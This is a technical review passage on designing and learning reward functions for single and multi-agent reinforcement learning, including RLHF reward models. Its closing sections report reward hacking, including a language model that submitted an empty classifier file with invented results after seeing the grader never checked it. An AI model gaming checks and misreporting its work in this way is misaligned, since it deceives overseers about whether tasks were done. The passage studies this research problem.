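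$$f_i = \frac{\text{times agent } i \text{ gathered food}}{\text{times it gathered food} + \text{times it repaired the shelter}}$$

The *specialisation ratio* is |f₁ − f₂|. For example, if one agent gathers food 300 times and makes 100 repairs, and the other gathers food 50 times and makes 950 repairs, then f₁ = 300/400 = 0.75, f₂ = 50/1000 = 0.05, and the ratio is 0.70. A ratio of 1 means that one agent did all the gathering and the other did all the repairs. The ratio measures only how the agents divided the work, so a team can have a high ratio and still gather little food.

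With similar computing time, the separate-reward team generally had a much higher ratio than the objective-reward team. Its shelter agent also spent more of its time at the shelter.

The learned weights differed in the same way. In most of 100 runs, one agent ended with a slightly positive weight and the other with a slightly negative one. The conference version describes the lower weight as close to zero. The agent with the positive weight tended to travel and find food, while the other had little incentive to leave the shelter. Both agents had started with the same reward and no assigned jobs.

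Liu and colleagues also plotted the average weights over time, after sorting the agents in each run by which had the larger weight. This sorting would produce a gap between the averages even if the weights differed only by chance, but two other observations make chance an unlikely explanation. In Pursuit, which has no separate roles, the agents' weights ended up close together in most runs. In Food-Shelter, Liu and colleagues report in the conference version, scores were lower in runs that did not end with one positive weight and one near zero. In Pursuit, scores were instead lower in runs where the agents did not both learn similar positive weights.

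At the greatest planning depths, the objective-reward team in Food-Shelter specialised at least as much as the separate-reward team. An agent that plans far enough ahead and has a model of its teammate can, without a different reward, see which job needs doing. Liu and colleagues explain that at the greatest depth the agents are no longer limited in their planning, so a learned reward can't help.

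This explanation is probably too strong. An eight-step plan made at the shelter still can't include gathering food from an outermost corridor, which takes nine steps. The objective-reward team also caught up only in specialisation. At every time limit, its best score was below that of the teams with learned rewards. The learned rewards may therefore have improved both how the agents divided their jobs and how well they did them.

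### An extra action for the shelter agent

In another Food-Shelter experiment, Liu and colleagues added a Stay action, which is useful for guarding the shelter but wastes the food agent's time. It also makes planning harder, because going from four actions to five raises the number of eight-move sequences from 65,536 to 390,625. The shelter agent gains little from Stay because it could already remain in place by moving against the bottom edge of the grid.

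All the teams they tested did worse with the extra action, but the loss was smaller for those that learned separate rewards. Liu and colleagues counted how often the food agent used Stay at two planner settings:

| | Objective reward | Separate learned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| One planner setting | 1,113 | 185 |
| Another planner setting | 683 | 140 |

In a lifetime of 5,000 steps, 1,113 uses would be 22 per cent of the agent's actions and 185 would be less than 4 per cent. The reward can have this effect because its inverse-recency feature always gives a bonus of zero for standing still and, if θ is positive, a positive bonus for any move to another square. The food agent thus has a reason to keep moving even when its plan doesn't reach any food. The two agents' weights also differed more when Stay was available.

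### Seven models of a teammate

The main experiments used whichever teammate model had worked best in each world. To check whether reward learning depended on this choice, Liu and colleagues tried seven models. Each one estimates the probabilities of the teammate's actions from past behaviour, but they differ in what they take into account. The last two columns give the number of situations a model would have to distinguish if every combination of locations could occur:

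| Information used | Food-Shelter | Pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Teammate's location | 35 | 25 |
| Location of food or prey | 5 | 25 |
| Teammate's location and food or prey | 175 | 625 |
| Own location | 35 | 25 |
| Own location and food or prey | 175 | 625 |
| All three locations | 6,125 | 15,625 |

With every model, the team that learned rewards (separate ones in Food-Shelter, a common one in Pursuit) scored higher than the team that used the objective reward. So the advantage of reward learning doesn't depend on having the best model, though the choice of model still had a large effect on the score.

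In Food-Shelter, the best model used only the teammate's location. All three models that included the agent's own location did worse than the one that used no information. Size may partly explain the most detailed model's poor result, since it has more possible situations than there are steps in a lifetime. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the model that uses only the agent's own location has 35 situations, as many as the best model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the food agent moves around so much that including its own location makes its teammate harder to model.

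In Pursuit, the more detailed the model, the better the results. The teammate's next move depends on where both agents and the prey are. Every chase also starts from the same positions, so the agents probably see many of the same situations repeatedly, which gives even a detailed model enough data.

The teammate model also affected which rewards the agents learned. With the best model in Food-Shelter, one agent's weight quickly became positive and the other's negative. With the most detailed model, both weights were negative on average, so neither agent had a bonus for exploring. In Pursuit, both weights rose faster with the most detailed model than with the model that used only the teammate's location. An agent that predicts its teammate badly may therefore learn a poor reward as well as plan poorly.

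### Stability without a convergence proof

The agents usually settled into stable roles despite their shifting learning problems. Liu and colleagues tracked the specialisation ratio over 100 runs of Food-Shelter, and it approached 1 in more of the runs with separate learned rewards than with the objective reward. This is evidence that the agents' behaviour became stable in one small world, but it doesn't establish that their weights would converge in general.

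The convergence theorem for PGRD doesn't apply to these agents. It assumes a fixed model and an environment whose behaviour doesn't change, but each agent here keeps updating its model of a teammate that is also learning. PGRD with UCT had no convergence theorem even for a single agent, because its gradient is approximate.

In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, Wei, Han and Fu (2026) prove that their algorithm converges for a related problem. A leader offers extra payments to several followers, each with its own reward. The leader wants their combined behaviour to serve its objective, but also to keep the payments low. The algorithm adjusts the payments and the followers' policies together, under the constraint that each policy is optimal for its follower. It converges to a stationary point, which may not be the best solution. If a follower has several equally good policies, the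 method assumes that it will choose the one the leader prefers.

The proof requires that no follower's actions affect another follower's state. Neither domain meets this condition, because gathering food in Food-Shelter changes where the other agent can find more, and both agents in Pursuit influence the same prey. The proof also assumes that followers respond optimally to their payments, while Liu and colleagues' agents benefit from different rewards because they can't plan optimally.

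The 2014 results come from two agents in worlds of 35 and 25 squares. The agents knew the rules of their world perfectly, saw everything in it, and learned only one weight each. Liu and colleagues expect the work each agent does to learn a reward to stay the same in a larger team, because the agents learn in parallel. But each agent would have more teammates to predict, and its own actions would account for a smaller part of the objective reward from which it learns.

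## Reward learning in larger teams, and when it beats the shared reward

As a team grows, each agent's effect on the objective quickly becomes harder to detect. Suppose 101 agents each contribute 0 or 1 at every step, independently and with equal probability, and the objective reward is the sum of their contributions. One agent is trying to learn whether its action A, which contributes 1, is better than action B, which contributes 0. The other 100 agents' contributions have a total variance of 100 × 0.25 = 25, so they add noise with a standard deviation of 5 to an effect of size 1.

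If the agent tries each action n times, the difference between its two average rewards has a standard error of 5√(2/n). At n = 200 this is 0.5, half the size of the effect, so the agent needs about 200 samples of each action for its own effect to equal two standard errors. For a team of N agents, the same calculation gives 2(N − 1) samples of each action. The problem of working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result is called *credit assignment*.

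### Subtracting the rest of the team

Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, call the shared reward the "team game" solution, and object that it sidesteps the question of what reward each agent should have. Their alternative is now usually called the *difference reward*:

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

G is the objective reward, z describes what the whole team does, and z₋ᵢ is the same description with agent i removed. In the example, Dᵢ equals the agent's own contribution, so the agent can tell which action is better from a single sample of each.

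The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any change of action that raises Dᵢ raises G by the same amount. An agent therefore can't increase its difference reward at the team's expense. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), Wolpert and Tumer named this kind of reward the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never existed.

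Simpler individual rewards lack this protection. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* tests difference rewards on the bar problem, in which many people decide independently when to visit a bar that is unpleasant when crowded. In a simplified version, each of x visitors gets 10 − x units of enjoyment, so the total is x(10 − x), which is highest at 25 with five visitors. If each agent is rewarded for its own enjoyment, a sixth visitor still gains 4, and agents keep coming until there are nine and the total is only 9. With difference rewards, the sixth agent stays at home because its visit would lower the total from 25 to 24, giving it a reward of −1.

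The designer can subtract other quantities, and according to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, the reward stays aligned with G if the subtracted term depends only on the other agents. The *aristocrat utility* subtracts the average result of the agent's possible actions, which removes more of the noise but is harder to compute. In general, no reward can be both fully aligned and free of noise from the other agents. In the bar problem, for example, whether an agent should go depends on how many others are going, so an aligned reward has to vary with their choices.

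In tasks with many steps, an agent's action also changes what happens later. To keep the reward aligned, the designer therefore has to remove everything the action affects, which Wolpert and Tumer call the agent's *effect set*. If every agent affects everything, this leaves nothing useful to subtract, and all the agents again receive the same reward.

### A derived reward and a searched one

A designer derives a difference reward from the objective with a formula. Unlike solving the optimal rewards problem, this requires no search and doesn't take into account how the agents plan or learn.

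The difference reward makes up for only one limit, having too little data to separate an agent's own effect from everyone else's. Because it leaves each agent's best response to its teammates unchanged, it doesn't make up for a short planning depth or a wrong model. It also doesn't assign roles. In the earlier example of two agents that earn 1 only if they choose different jobs, either agent alone would earn nothing, so Dᵢ equals the shared team reward and the agents may still choose at random.

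Potential-based shaping has a similar limit in teams. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues combine it with difference rewards in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They note that shaping provably leaves the team's *Nash equilibria* unchanged, meaning the sets of policies in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. A poor equilibrium therefore remains an equilibrium, although the extra reward may help the agents learn a better one.

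To calculate Dᵢ, the designer also has to know what G would have been for a hypothetical team. This is trivial in the additive example, but most tasks require a simulator or a learned estimate.

### A learned reward for each StarCraft unit

Du, Han and colleagues (2019), in *LIIR*, learn the individual rewards instead. Their method gives each agent its own bonus and adjusts all the bonuses by meta-gradient, as LIRPG does for a single agent:

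```
repeat:
  1. all agents act; record observations, actions and team reward
  for each agent i:
    2. guidance reward ← team reward + λ × agent i's learned bonus
    3. train agent i's proxy critic to predict its guidance return
    4. update agent i's policy using its proxy critic
  5. change the bonuses in the direction that raises the
     expected team return of the updated policies
```

The *proxy critic* is a value function for one agent's guidance reward. Since each agent has a different bonus, the same team result can strengthen one agent's action and weaken another's. Line 5 uses only the team reward, so the objective stays the same.

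If each agent's bonus has its own parameters, it can change only that agent's next policy. The meta-gradient therefore depends on how one agent's policy affects the team's result, an effect that was hard to estimate in the team of 101. Unlike a difference reward, a learned bonus doesn't avoid this noise. The agent could have learned to choose action A from the same data that line 5 needs to establish that A deserves a bonus.

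The bonus has to help in some other way, perhaps by arriving sooner than the team reward or because its network generalizes to new situations. Du and colleagues also combine reward learning with a central critic, which can reduce the noise. Earlier work used such a critic to give the agents separate credit.

They tested LIIR on battles in the video game StarCraft II, with one agent controlling each unit. Two of the maps have teams of three and eight marines. The other two have mixed teams of five and eight, made up of Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and Zealots, which fight at close range. The comparison included independent learners, a learner with a central critic, and two methods designed for credit assignment:

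- COMA trains a central critic to predict the team's return for any combination of actions. It credits each agent with the difference between its chosen action and the average of its alternatives, much like the aristocrat utility.
- QMIX combines the agents' separate value estimates into one estimate for the team. The combined estimate can never fall when one agent's estimate rises.

All of these train on the shared team reward. NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, concluded overall that LIIR outperformed them. But individual reviewers, whose reviews NeurIPS also published, identified weaknesses in the evidence. One observed that many of the learned reward curves overlap, and asked whether the agents received different incentives. If they didn't, one learned reward for the whole team might have worked as well. The reviewers also asked how the researchers tuned λ, and why only one of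 the four maps came from the original tests of COMA.

### Successors and stronger baselines

Later methods produce or combine the bonuses differently. *AIIR-MIX* (2023) computes each agent's bonus with an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give different inputs. It then combines the bonus and the team reward through a nonlinear network instead of adding them. It outperformed several other methods in StarCraft, and tests that removed parts of it supported both changes. *LIGS* uses a separate adaptive mechanism to generate rewards from the task and the agents' joint behaviour. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) incorporates general human expertise and describes individual rewards as particularly important when the team reward is sparse.

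An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used more careful tuning. The researchers trained teams with PPO on the shared reward alone, with LIRPG's learned bonus, with a standard novelty bonus, and with both bonuses. They chose the reward weights using three random seeds and evaluated the teams on ten others, so a lucky tuning run could not count as a result. The best weights were 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495. If these are in the order the rewards were listed, the learned bonus had the smallest weight. It may still have had a substantial effect, because its network can produce larger numbers to compensate.

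Learners that use only the shared reward have since improved. Multi-agent PPO and other recent methods win nearly every battle on most of the standard StarCraft maps, so a learned reward couldn't raise their win rates much there. Even independent learners do well. A policy that sees only the time step also does well on many maps, so a high win rate on those maps is weak evidence of coordination. LIIR's advantage over the 2019 baselines therefore doesn't show that a learned reward would improve a strong team today.

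These learners still have difficulties on other tasks. QMIX, for example, does much worse when its combining rule can't represent how the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do. A designer could respond with a learned reward, but could also use a better critic or a less restrictive combining rule.

Individual rewards can also do harm. Böhmer, Rashid and Whiteson (2019) found that an unreliable exploration bonus can prevent decentralised agents from learning the optimal policy. They instead give the bonus only to an additional, centralised agent, which shares control and experience with the others during training. The decentralised agents benefit from the exploration but learn only from the team reward.

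In *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and colleagues instead train two policies for each agent, one on a dense individual reward and one on the sparse team reward, and limit how far the two policies can differ. In simulated football and other tasks, this improved the team policy even when the individual rewards were misleading. Both methods keep a policy that learns from the objective, so a bad guidance reward does less damage.

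### Evolved rewards in Capture the Flag

The largest experiment with evolved team rewards is in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018). *Science* published a later version in 2019. Two teams of two play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. To score, a player must carry the opposing team's flag back to their team's base while their own flag is there. Players can tag opponents to send them back to their base. A game lasts five minutes, or 4,500 agent steps, and the team with the most captures wins.

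The objective is to win, but one result after 4,500 steps gives an agent very little to learn from. Each agent therefore has its own table **w** of 13 rewards for game events, such as picking up the flag or being tagged. The inner loop trains policy π to maximise these rewards, and the outer loop looks for the table that leads to the most wins:

$$J_{\text{inner}}(\pi \mid \mathbf{w}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{w}(\rho_t)\right], \qquad J_{\text{outer}}(\mathbf{w}) = P(\text{the agent's team wins})$$

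where ρ_t is the event at step t. The inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning. The outer loop is *population-based training*, an evolutionary search that runs while the agents are learning.

Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents together, choosing teammates and opponents of similar skill from the same population. Periodically, the program compared two agents, using their ratings to estimate how often a team of two copies of one would beat two copies of the other. If one agent was clearly worse, by a threshold of 70 per cent, it copied the better one's policy, rewards and learning settings. Each copied reward then had a 5 per cent chance of changing by 20 per cent up or down. The agent played at least 1,000 more games before it could change again.

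Because an agent copies the policy too, it doesn't have to learn the game again for every new reward. The search therefore takes much less computation than evolutionary methods that start each candidate from scratch. But the search also favours rewards that work quickly, and Jaderberg and colleagues list this greediness as a limitation. A reward may also survive only because it came with a good policy.

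Training lasted about 450,000 games. Early on, the agents had a large reward for picking up the opposing team's flag. This reward later fell, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for letting them capture a flag doubled. The agents also spent more time defending their base towards the end of training.

To measure what the evolved rewards added, Jaderberg and colleagues trained another population with the points that Quake awards by default. They tested the agents on "fetch", a version of the game without opponents, in which two copies of an agent try to capture as many flags as they can. The agents in this table had trained only on the full game:

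| Training method | Flags per match in fetch |
|---|---|
| Quake points, playing against itself | 9 |
| Quake points, population | 14 |
| Evolved rewards, population | 23 |
| Evolved rewards, population, memory at two timescales | 37 |

The second and third rows differ only in the reward, so evolving the rewards raised the score from 14 to 23. This added almost no computation, since both populations use the same training procedure. The last row adds a neural network with a fast and a slow part, which made an even larger difference.

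The comparison isn't only between fixed and evolved numbers, though, because the researchers also chose the starting signs of the rewards:

| Event | Quake points | Starting sign of evolved reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent captures the flag | 6 | + |
| Teammate captures the flag | 5 | + |
| Agent tags an opponent who has the flag | 2 | + |
| Agent picks up the flag | 1 | + |
| Teammate picks up the flag | 0 | + |
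| Agent is tagged | 0 | − |
| Opponents capture the flag | 0 | − |

Seven of the 13 events, including all the bad ones, earn no Quake points. The evolved rewards gave these events values of random size from the start, and changes of 20 per cent cannot change a reward's sign. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the initial signs rather than from evolution. Training a population on random, fixed rewards with the same signs would have separated the two effects. The events also distinguish an agent's own captures from its teammate's, so the designer had already done part of the credit assignment.

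An agent trained by self-play with only a reward for winning learned nothing. This suggests that the objective reward was too sparse, but that agent also lacked a population of different opponents. The experiment has no population trained on winning alone, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of replacing the objective reward.

The complete agents were better than the human players they met. Synced (2019) reports an Elo rating of 1,600 for them, 1,300 for strong human players and 1,050 for average ones. Jaderberg and colleagues add the ratings of teammates, so two agents would lead two strong humans by 600 points, which corresponds to winning 97 per cent of games. But these ratings measure the whole system, including the agents' faster reactions and more accurate tagging.

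### Games without a shared objective

In a *mixed-motive* game, the players have separate payoffs that partly conflict. Suppose each of four players can pay 1 into a common pot, which is then tripled and divided equally among them. Each contribution returns 0.75 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.25 and the other three gain 2.25 between them. If each player maximises its own payoff, nobody contributes and nobody gains anything, whereas each would gain 2 if all four contributed.

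A guidance reward that adds φ times the other players' total payoff to the agent's own will lead it to contribute if −0.25 + 2.25φ > 0, or φ > 1/9. Whether evolution produces such altruism depends on whether selection acts on individuals or groups. In a group with three contributors, the player who contributes nothing gains 2.25 while the others gain 1.25 each, so competition between individuals favours a low φ. Selection between groups favours a φ above 1/9, because a group of four contributors gains 8 in total and a group of non-contributors gains nothing.

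Agents can also learn to transfer reward to each other. A player gains 0.75 when another contributes, so both are better off if it gives the contributor between 0.25 and 0.75 in return. Wei and colleagues' leader offers its followers incentives of this kind.

The optimal rewards problem doesn't apply directly here, because the game supplies no single objective reward. The designer has to choose one first, such as the total payoff or the payoff of the worst-off player. The choice matters because, by total payoff, a result in which one player gets 8 and the rest get nothing is as good as one in which everyone gets 2.

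### When a learned reward is worth having

For teams that do have a shared objective, the evidence for each condition varies in strength:

| Condition for a learned reward to beat the shared one | Status |
|---|---|
| With the shared reward, the team falls short of the best score possible | Proved necessary, because a reward can affect the score only through behaviour |
| The reward space contains a reward that these agents can use to do better | Necessary by definition; only experiments show which features help |
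| The agents have enough experience to find it | Shown in experiments; the figure of 2(N − 1) samples holds only for the additive example |
| The search is cheaper than other ways to get the same improvement | Shown against deeper planning in teams of two; conjectured for larger teams |
| The agents have different roles, if separate rewards are to beat a common one | Shown in two small worlds; conjectured for larger teams |

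The first condition applies to the team as a whole. Two agents that plan perfectly may still fall short because neither can tell what the other will do.

A designer who isn't sure that the roles differ could start with a common learned reward, since it is easier to learn and still allows some specialisation.

The condition on compute is the least certain for large teams. Evolving rewards in Capture the Flag took little extra compute only because the researchers were already training a population of 30 agents, which a designer would otherwise have to train. All of these experiments used games or small simulated worlds, and none used a team of language-model agents. Even a difference reward could take a lot of compute for such a team. Calculating it for all N agents would take N extra runs of each task, each with a different agent missing, unless the designer could estimate the results another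 way.

The shared reward is enough if the agents plan far enough ahead and predict each other well, or if a strong learner has enough data to come close to the best score, as on most of the StarCraft maps. It may also be enough in a small team, where each agent can see its own effect after a few trials. In a large team whose objective is a sum of separate contributions, the shared reward is a poor signal, but the designer can calculate the difference reward instead of searching for a reward.

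## Learned rewards under a changed agent, environment or objective

A guidance reward that once helped an agent can do harm after the agent gets an upgrade or moves to a new environment, or after the designer discovers a mistake in the objective. This matters because a designer who has found a good reward will probably want to keep it.

### A better planner that never eats

In the line of four positions with food at one end, a guidance reward of 0.4 for position 1, 0.8 for position 2 and 1 for food led a depth-1 agent to eat every three steps, which is the best possible. Suppose the designer gives the same reward to an agent that maximises its average reward over the whole future. If this agent keeps eating, each cycle takes three steps and earns

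$$\frac{0.4 + 0.8 + 1}{3} = 0.733 \text{ per step}$$

If it walks to position 2 and stays there, it earns 0.8 per step. It therefore stays, and never eats.

Only heavy discounting prevents this. From position 2, staying forever is worth 0.8/(1 − γ), and repeating the eating cycle is worth (1 + 0.4γ + 0.8γ²)/(1 − γ³). Staying is worth more whenever γ is above 0.5, and most designers use values much closer to 1.

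The agent doesn't have to be very far-sighted either. At position 2, a depth-2 agent can eat and then move to position 1, for a total of 1.4, or stay and then eat, for 1.8. It stays. At the next step it makes the same calculation and stays again. The table gives the number of steps per meal for four rewards:

| Planning depth | Objective reward | 0.4, 0.8 and 1 | 0.2, 0.4 and 1 | Potential-based version |
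|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | Never eats | Never eats | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | Never eats | Never eats | 3 |
| 4 or more | 3 | Never eats | 3 | 3 |

Upgrading an agent that uses the objective reward never makes it perform worse. But if the agent keeps the original guidance reward, one extra level of planning turns it from the best possible agent into one that starves, and the designer could not have discovered this by testing the depth-1 agent. A designer who upgrades an agent should therefore search for a new reward, or at least compare the old one with the objective reward on the new agent.

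Halving the two position bonuses stops the most far-sighted agents from waiting, because the eating cycle then earns 0.533 per step and waiting earns only 0.4. Agents with depths of 2 and 3 still wait, which a designer who tested only the weakest and strongest agents would miss.

The potential-based version gives a reward of 0.4 for each step to the right and 0.2 for eating, and it is safe at every depth. But shaping can't make up for a wrong model. Gupta and colleagues proved that shaping leaves a policy gradient learner's average update unchanged and can make the updates noisier.

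### Rewards tuned to one learner

Handwritten rewards have the same weakness. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92 per cent had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They then tested how well a reward that suits one learner suits another.

One experiment used the Hungry-Thirsty world and allowed nine values for each of the reward's four numbers. Excluding rewards that obviously favoured standing at the water left 5,196. Ten Q-learners trained on each reward, and its score was the number of steps on which they weren't hungry. The rewards were ranked by this score, then ranked again after one setting of the learner was changed.

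The two rankings had little in common. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the correlation was 0.07 when the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when the learning rate changed from 0.25 to 0.05. For a smaller set of 107 rewards and four learning algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

Chance accounts for some of this, because each score is an average over only ten agents and many rewards may be about equally good. One reward scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. Booth and colleagues had picked it for its large difference, and in 30 new runs the gap was smaller but still very large, with averages of about 139,000 and 15,000. The best reward for one setting also beat the leading rewards from another in 16 of 18 tests. In one comparison, however, the objective reward itself was best for both PPO and A2C.

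Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely. In the optimal rewards problem, the designer fits the reward to one learner on purpose. This becomes a mistake when the designer changes the learner or uses the reward to compare learners. For example, a researcher who removes one component of an algorithm and sees the score fall may conclude that the component was useful, when the score fell only because the reward was fitted to the complete algorithm.

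In a second study, 30 experts had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same world. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a harsh test, because the experts only had to do well with the algorithm they chose.

For 16 of the 30 experts, even an agent that maximised the submitted reward perfectly would fail at the task in at least some layouts. One expert gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and 1 for neither. The optimal policy under this reward is to drink forever, much like waiting next to the food in the line environment. Most of the experts had rated how good each situation was without working out how much reward an agent could collect by staying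 in it.

### Reward models as teachers

Training a language model also depends on how well the reward suits the learner. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a developer trains a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a language model can still learn poorly from an accurate reward model.

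Suppose a language model gives one of two answers with equal probability. As with the two-armed slot machine, the policy gradient is 0.25 times the difference between their rewards. A reward model that scores the answers 0.51 and 0.50 ranks them correctly but produces a gradient of only 0.0025, a hundredth of the gradient produced by scores of 1 and 0.

Multiplying every reward by 100 would fix this example. It may not help when there are many answers, because the reward model may use most of its range on answers that the language model almost never gives, and score the common ones nearly alike. Razin and colleagues measure the spread among the answers the language model actually gives, which they call *reward variance*:

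$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\,(r(y) - r(y'))^2\,\right]$$

where y and y′ are two answers drawn independently from the language model. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to Var(r)^(−1/3). If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer.

Because the variance depends on which answers are likely, the best reward model can differ between language models. Suppose answers A and B are both excellent, but one reward model gives a high score only to A and another only to B. A language model that sometimes gives A but almost never B learns quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse holds for a language model that sometimes gives B but almost never A. Razin and colleagues use this construction in their proof, with a simplified language model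 that has a separate adjustable number for each answer.

They also trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model's scores in place of true human preferences. These are four of the rewards they compared:

| Reward | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the language model's own answers | 66% | 0.630 |
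| Reward model trained on answers from a standard dataset | 59% | 0.314 |
| True reward | 100% | 0.256 |
| True reward with the differences compressed | 100% | 0.111 |

The compressed reward ranks every pair correctly, but training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of these models worked better than training on the true reward itself. This is weak mitigation in a modern system, where the limit is a short training run.

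The advantage didn't last with longer training. Under an inaccurate reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, because the language model learned to exploit the reward model's errors. The best reward for a short run may therefore be a poor choice for a long one.

Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four publicly available reward models and found that the best reward model depended on the language model. One reward model's scores had the highest variance for every language model, and training with it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much. Only accuracy matters if the developer uses the reward model just to choose the best of several finished answers, since a perfect ranking is then always optimal.

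### A reward as evidence about the objective

A change of environment can make a reward misleading even if the agent stays the same. The Dark Room reward also worked in the Windy world, but rewards that depend on particular things in the environment are less reliable. An expert in Booth and colleagues' study wrote a reward that was valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners but not when they were in opposite ones.

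*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent should treat a designed reward as evidence about the objective, and only for the kind of environment the designer had in mind. The paper starts from Singh and colleagues' reward design problem, but assumes that it is the designer who is limited and makes mistakes.

Let w\* be the weights of the true objective and w̃ the weights the designer wrote down for training environment M̃. The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in training:

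$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\, w^* \cdot \phi(\xi) \;\big|\; \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \,\big]\Big)$$

ξ is a course of events that results when agent π uses reward w̃, φ(ξ) is the list of its features, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Using Bayes' rule, the agent works backwards from w̃ to a probability for each possible w\*.

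Suppose a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and for preferring dirt paths to grass, and has never thought about lava. There was no lava in training, so a weight of −10, 0 or +10 on lava would have led to the same behaviour. The written reward therefore gives no evidence about lava, and the robot should remain as uncertain about it as before. If it considers −10 and +10 equally likely, they average to zero, and a robot that maximises the average will still cross lava to save a few steps. To prevent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add *risk-averse* planning, which penalises plans whose value differs greatly between the plausible objectives.

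Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in small grids where lava appeared only after training, on 5 per cent of the squares. A robot using their method avoided the lava much more often than one that took the written reward literally. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during training but conflicting readings of the lava. The literal robot went to squares that only one sensor identified as the target, while the robot using the method went to a target that both identified. The method also helped when the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no indicator for lava. It did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had not been trained on lava and sometimes labelled it as a target.

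This caution makes the robot avoid good surprises too, such as a pot of gold. The inference is also slow because the agent has to solve a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several training environments. The designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the method combines these rewards as separate pieces of evidence about a single objective.

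This inference can fail when applied to a learned guidance reward. In Fish-or-Bait, the best reward for a short-lived agent punished eating fish, although the designer valued fish most. If the robot assumes that the designer wrote this reward for a nearly optimal agent, as in the 2017 experiments, it will conclude that the designer dislikes fish. The formula can give the right answer only if π describes the limited agent the designer chose the reward for. A designer who still knows the objective can avoid the problem by searching for a new reward in the new environment.

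### Errors in the objective

A new search helps only if the designer can measure the objective correctly. All the search methods described so far assume this. Suppose the measured score of a history h is

$$\hat{F}(h) = F(h) + e(h)$$

where F is what the designer wants and e is the error. The outer loop maximises the average of F + e, so it favours rewards that lead to large errors as well as rewards that lead to good results. Averaging over more lifetimes removes random errors. It doesn't remove a systematic one, such as a test that a broken program can pass, and a more thorough search is more likely to find it.

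The outer loop can thus correct a bad guidance reward but not a bad objective. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the method could reduce the weight of a misleading hint because it scored the results with a correct objective. If the objective is wrong, a guidance reward may make matters worse by leading a weak agent to a loophole it would not have found alone.

Researchers call the exploitation of such errors *reward hacking*. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward, which require the designer to change what is rewarded, from bugs or missing constraints in the environment, which require the designer to fix the environment. The boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment define the task together.

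Stronger agents should be better at finding loopholes in a flawed reward, and some experiments support this. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports that larger models, longer training and finer control over actions could all lower the true reward while the flawed reward rose or stayed the same. Sometimes the true reward fell suddenly. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a coding environment in which visible reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size.

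*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models from 2024 and 2025 on realistic office and programming tasks with possible shortcuts. One model, told to train and evaluate a classifier, read the program that checked submissions, saw that the program never opened the classifier file, and submitted an empty file with invented results. The share of tasks in which a model exploited a shortcut ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

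DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, but its later training relied mainly on imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Its exploit rate was 0.6 per cent. If each task in a chain counts once, R1-Zero had 25 exploits in 180 tasks and DeepSeek-V3 had 1. The difference is too large to be chance, but the models' later training also differed in other ways. Closing off the shortcuts reduced the exploit rate by 88 per cent without lowering the success rate. Models that rarely cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder ones, so a low rate may not hold on different tasks.

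Other evidence suggests the opposite. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not tests that combined them. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and joining separately, and the hidden ones might check both in one query. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests was smaller for stronger models but never reached zero.

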